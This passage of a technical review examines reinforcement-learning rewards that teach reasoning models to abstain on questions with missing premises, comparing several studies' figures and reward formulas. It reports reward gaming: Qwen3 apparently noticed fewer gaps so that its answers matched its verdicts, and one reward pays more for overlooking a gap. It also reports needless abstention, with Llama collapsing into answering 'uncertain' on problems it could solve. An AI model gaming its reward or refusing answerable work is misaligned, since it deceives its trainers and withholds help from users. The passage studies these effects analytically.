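| Qwen3 30B | Prompting | 72.8 | 65.8 | 98.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Simple reward | 69.4 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 93.4 |

The simple reward raised abstention by 34 and 43 points with hardly any needless abstention. But prompting did about as well without training. Much of what training added was therefore probably a willingness to check for missing premises rather than a new skill.

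Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention further, but it also reduced correct answers to answerable questions by more than the last column shows. That column seems to leave out abstentions, because one intermediate version of Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of the answerable questions but had a correct rate of 89.0%. If so, the share of all answerable questions answered correctly fell from 92% to about 80% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to about 88% for Qwen3.

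Reinforcement learning reduced needless abstention rather than causing it. After the imitation stage alone, the DeepSeek model abstained on 11% of answerable questions and Qwen3 on 23%. GRPO without the length adjustment cut these rates to 6% and 4%, and with the adjustment the rates were 8% and 5%. This is the expected effect of a penalty for needless abstention.

After Judge-Then-Solve, the models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a missing premise. The reward can raise this rate by making the models detect fewer missing premises, even if they get no better at acting on the ones they detect. On an unanswerable question, a model earns 1 in total if it judges the question unanswerable but answers anyway, and 2 if it judges the question answerable and answers, because its final response then matches its verdict.

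Some of that seems to have happened with Qwen3. When trained with imitation, GRPO and the length adjustment but no verdict, it noticed 78.0% of the gaps and abstained on 69.2% of the questions. With the verdict, it noticed 72.9% and abstained on 72.4%. The difference between noticing and abstaining shrank by 8.3 points, of which 5.1 came from noticing less often. The DeepSeek model showed no such decline in noticing.

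Gu and colleagues also checked whether training with the simple reward had made the models worse at hard maths. They used 450 answerable problems from Omni-Math, a set of olympiad-level questions, and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct (pass@8). Qwen3 scored 86.44% before training and 86.89% after, and the DeepSeek model scored 76.67% before and 77.78% after. These are gains of two and five problems, so the scores barely changed. Responses also became shorter, with Qwen3's average falling from 44,000 to 34,800 tokens.

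But pass@8 is a poor test for needless abstention. Suppose a model used to solve a problem in 90% of its attempts and now abstains in half of them. It would still have a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts. The score shows that the models can still solve these problems after training, but it doesn't measure how often they abstain on them needlessly.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

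Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, started from a related observation. The models they tested needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify that something was missing, and then kept going. By contrast, 83 people who answered similar questions took about as long over the unanswerable ones as over the others. The researchers therefore designed a GRPO reward that favours stopping once the gap is found:

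$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,c - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no such sentence occurs in the first 1,000 tokens, the last term is 0.

When a model writes 20 sentences of reasoning about an unanswerable question, it earns 0.95 if it notices the missing premise in sentence 18 and abstains. If it notices in sentence 5, continues to the end and then abstains, it earns 0.63, or 0.13 if it answers instead. A model that answers without ever noticing the gap earns 0.5, so this reward is also higher for overlooking a gap than for noticing it and answering.

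When a maths problem has a number deleted, the first gap a solver finds is often enough to show that the problem can't be solved. To label "Anna is quick" Unknown in a logic problem, however, the model has to keep searching after it notices that the premises don't say whether she is rested, because a different rule might still imply that she is quick. This reward would penalise that further search.

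The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. They came from AbstentionBench and from QuestBench, whose grade-school maths problems each lack one variable. In every prompt, the researchers warned the model that information might be missing and told it to stop as soon as it noticed. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward for correctness alone and with one that subtracted a penalty for length.

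Abstention on unanswerable questions improved by 14.7% on average, according to the abstract. The figure in the results section is a rise of 17.5 points, apparently averaged over all three rewards. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with the new reward, 2 with a reward for correctness alone and 9 with the length penalty. Reasoning became 44% shorter on average (53% on unanswerable questions and 35% on answerable ones).

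The new reward's advantage is more in efficiency than in abstention. On the AbstentionBench questions that were neither subjective nor based on a false premise, training with the new reward raised the smaller models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 69% to 77%, while training for correctness alone raised it to 85%. Accuracy on the answerable questions stayed at 72% with the new reward but fell to 69% with training for correctness alone.

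On 1,000 held-out questions, the trained Qwen3-4B model correctly abstained on 83% of the unanswerable ones and needlessly abstained on 18% of the answerable ones. The probe method of Liu and colleagues did worse in the same test, abstaining on 79% and 33% respectively. The untrained model also abstained correctly on 79%, but without its rate of needless abstention, we can't tell whether training raised or lowered that rate.

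One comparison suggests a larger drop in accuracy. On answerable grade-school problems, early checkpoints of the three smaller models scored 92% to 95%, while the final versions scored about 20 points lower, at 72% to 76%. However, the final scores are similar for all three rewards and oddly low for problems this easy, so the two sets of figures may come from different tests.

### Five kinds of response

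A plain "I don't know" is often less useful than a question about what is missing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* describes a reward that distinguishes five responses to a problem with a missing premise. Applied to Anna, it would work as follows:

- Asking "Is Anna rested?" earns 1.
- Answering "She is quick if she is rested" earns 0.6.
- Saying that the premises don't settle the question earns 0.3.
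- Answering "Assuming she is rested, she is quick" earns −0.3.
- Answering "She is quick" earns −1.

Only the response worth 0.3 corresponds to the label Unknown. The conditional answer is a more informative version of that response. Asking for more information has no counterpart in a logic problem, where the solver has only the premises given.

The researchers used DeepScaleR, which Shi and colleagues also used, to generate 120,000 problems with a missing premise. They then used a language model to filter out those that were still answerable. Based on a check against human labels, about 6% of the problems that passed the filter were answerable, and on those the reward encouraged needless questions.

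The main runs used Proximal Policy Optimization, with about 30% of the training problems missing a premise. Each model also had two comparison runs, one trained only on answerable problems and the other on a mix of both kinds with a reward for "I don't know". GPT-5 graded responses to 274 test problems with missing premises, in steps of 25, from 0 for making up an answer to 100 for asking for the missing information. Each table cell gives that score, followed by percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of answerable grade-school math problems.

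| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Answerable problems only | Reward for "I don't know" | Five-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 / 83.7 | 8.7 / 93.9 | 48.7 / 88.0 | 51.7 / 91.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 / 88.0 | 5.3 / 94.8 | 49.4 / 89.7 | 57.2 / 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 / 80.4 | 6.2 / 84.2 | 51.3 / 83.3 | 53.6 / 81.4 |

A score near 50 is hard to interpret, because a model would get exactly 50 either by abstaining on every problem or by asking for the missing premise on half of them and making up answers to the rest. Models trained with the five-level reward scored only 2 to 8 points higher than those trained with a reward for "I don't know", and the test uses the same categories as the five-level reward. The Qwen3 models lost less accuracy on GSM8K with the five-level reward than with the "I don't know" reward, but Llama lost slightly more.

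After training on answerable problems, both Qwen3 models were much less likely to respond to a missing premise, as Shi and colleagues would predict. But when the prompt told Qwen3-8B to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, its abstention score rose from 73% to 74% on the UMWP word problems and from 46% to 52% on the edited competition problems. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, refusals fell sharply even with that instruction.

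The training prompts probably explain the difference. If they lacked the instruction that Shi and colleagues always included, the model rarely wrote "I don't know" in training and so had little chance to unlearn it. The model also began with imitation training on the researchers' synthetic data, which may have made abstention more durable. If so, a model trained on logic puzzles could still answer "Unknown" when a prompt lists it as an option.

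The researchers varied the share of problems with a missing premise in shorter runs on 10,000 problems with Qwen3-8B:

| Share with a missing premise | Missing-premise score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 10 points as the share of unanswerable problems rose from 10% to 50%. One likely cause is needless questions and abstentions, but the researchers don't report how often these occurred. Another is less practice, since the total was fixed at 10,000 problems and the highest share left 5,000 answerable ones instead of 9,000. At that share, the GSM8K score was 82.1%, close to the 83.7% from before reinforcement learning.

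### Fixed rewards for admitting uncertainty

The clearest evidence on reward weights comes from a task with no missing premises. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that all have an answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed $u$ for saying "uncertain". Here "uncertain" can only mean that the model doesn't know the answer.

Let $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ be the shares of right, wrong and uncertain rollouts in a group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Under GRPO, an uncertain rollout has the advantage

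$$A_u = \frac{u-(P_r+u\,P_u)}{\sigma} = \frac{u\,(1-P_u)-P_r}{\sigma}, \qquad\text{which is negative when}\qquad \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w} > u.$$

Training therefore discourages "uncertain" on a question when the share of right answers among the determinate ones exceeds $u$. This is the reward inequality for a dataset without undecided items, applied to one group at a time. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two uncertain ones, a third of the determinate answers are right, so the uncertain rollouts get an advantage of +0.30 at $u = 0.5$ and −0.24 at $u = 0.2$.

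Zeng and colleagues tried rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with two models. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 19% of the maths test problems on average, and Qwen3-8B solved 75%. During training with a reward of 0.5 or more, Llama collapsed to answering "uncertain" every time. Qwen3 continued to give that answer close to 0% of the time with all three rewards. The inequality predicts this difference, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3 hardly ever answered "uncertain" even on problems it usually got wrong. It may have written "uncertain" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

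The next table shows how the reward affected Llama on MATH-500, a test of answerable competition problems. The first and last columns of figures are calculated from the published scores, assuming that the published F1 is the harmonic mean of the last two columns.

| Training | Problems answered | Correct when it answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45.8% | 46% |
| Reward of 0.2 | 69% | 41.0% | 28% |
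| Reward of 0.5 | 28% | 57.6% | 16% |
| Reward of 0.8 | 13% | 56.6% | 7% |
| UCPO | 74% | 61.0% | 45% |

The higher the reward for "uncertain", the more the model abstained on problems it had been able to solve. Even a reward of 0.2 made it abstain too often on MATH-500, where it had been right far more than 20% of the time. The training problems were probably harder than MATH-500, and the model learned to abstain on them and then also began abstaining on easier ones.

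On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the model trained with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining never abstained. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing earns more on average than abstaining. With a reward of 0.5, the model abstained on about 62% of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which it had scored 23%, but on only 17% of the questions in a general-knowledge test on which it had scored 65%.

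UCPO, their own method, replaces the fixed reward. It normalises the right and wrong rollouts among themselves and gives an uncertain rollout the advantage of a right one multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}\,(1-P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}\,P_u .$$

With the same two right, four wrong and two uncertain rollouts, $\gamma$ is +0.42 and training encourages "uncertain". With one right, one wrong and six uncertain rollouts, $\gamma$ is −0.34, so the incentive reverses before the model abstains on everything. On MATH-500, Llama kept nearly all its correct answers and abstained mostly where it would have been wrong.

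The method would need changes to teach a formal Unknown. It discards any group that does not contain both a right and a wrong determinate answer. No determinate answer is right on an undecided item, so the method would discard every group for that item.

### Needless abstention and the predicted threshold

The reward inequality predicts when a model that can't tell which questions are unanswerable gains by abstaining or asking. Under Gu and colleagues' simple reward, always abstaining earns an average of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of unanswerable questions, so the average is positive only if more than half are unanswerable. Under the five-level reward, always asking earns an average of $p$, assuming that a needless question earns 0. Always answering earns $(1-p)q-p$, where $q$ is the chance of solving an answerable problem, so asking earns more than answering when $q < 2p/(1-p)$.

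| Reward | Unanswerable share | Abstaining or asking pays if the model solves | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, simple reward | Not given | Never, up to a share of 50% | About 1% |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 60% | Any share of them | 18% in one model |
| *Ask, Condition or Abstain* | 10%, 30%, 50% | Under 22%, under 86%, any share | Not given (GSM8K accuracy 92%, 90%, 82%) |
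| Zeng and colleagues, fixed reward | 0% | Under 20%, under 50%, under 80% | 31%, 72%, 87% (Llama, MATH-500) |

Needless abstention was least common where it was penalized and most common where the reward for abstaining was high compared with the model's success rate. This pattern fits the inequality, but the rows also differ in their models and tests. Only Zeng and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and reported the results. Tsvilodub and colleagues write that changing the weight on correctness had limited impact, but they give no figures.

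The models trained on missing premises did better than the inequality predicts for a model that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. At a share of 60%, such a model would earn the most by always abstaining, but none of Tsvilodub and colleagues' models always abstained. These models could solve most of the answerable questions, so they rarely lacked correct answers to reward, whereas on GraphLA ANCHOR had to supply them. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues' Llama solved few maths problems, and no missing premise marked the ones on which it should abstain.

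### How close these tasks come to a formal Unknown

The QuestBench problems are the closest match, because removing a variable leaves the answer undetermined, and a program could check this. The edited competition problems are similar in principle, but people or language models judged whether they still had an answer. The test in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* includes a few logic puzzles. In one, five girls sit in a row, and the only clue in the edited version is that Rekha sits with Shalini and Neetu, which isn't enough to determine who is in the middle. AbstentionBench's subjective questions and the "uncertain" of Zeng and colleagues are much less similar, since a prover couldn't verify either.

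None of the four studies measured the effect on a three-label logic task. Tsvilodub and colleagues included ProofWriter among their side checks, but only to show that the new reward did no more damage than the alternatives. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that varies the reward for Unknown on such a dataset.

In the earlier example, a third of the items were undecided and the model found 70% of the existing proofs, so after a failed search the item was undecided with a probability of 0.625. If a wrong Unknown carries a penalty of $d$, answering Unknown has an expected reward of $0.625-0.375\,d$, and guessing between True and False has one of 0.19. With Gu and colleagues' penalty of 1, Unknown is still the better answer, at 0.25. Above a penalty of about 1.17, guessing has the higher expected reward, and accuracy on Unknown should start to fall. A penalty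 below that level would keep Unknown the best choice after a failed search, while giving the model more reason to search a little longer than it would have with no penalty.
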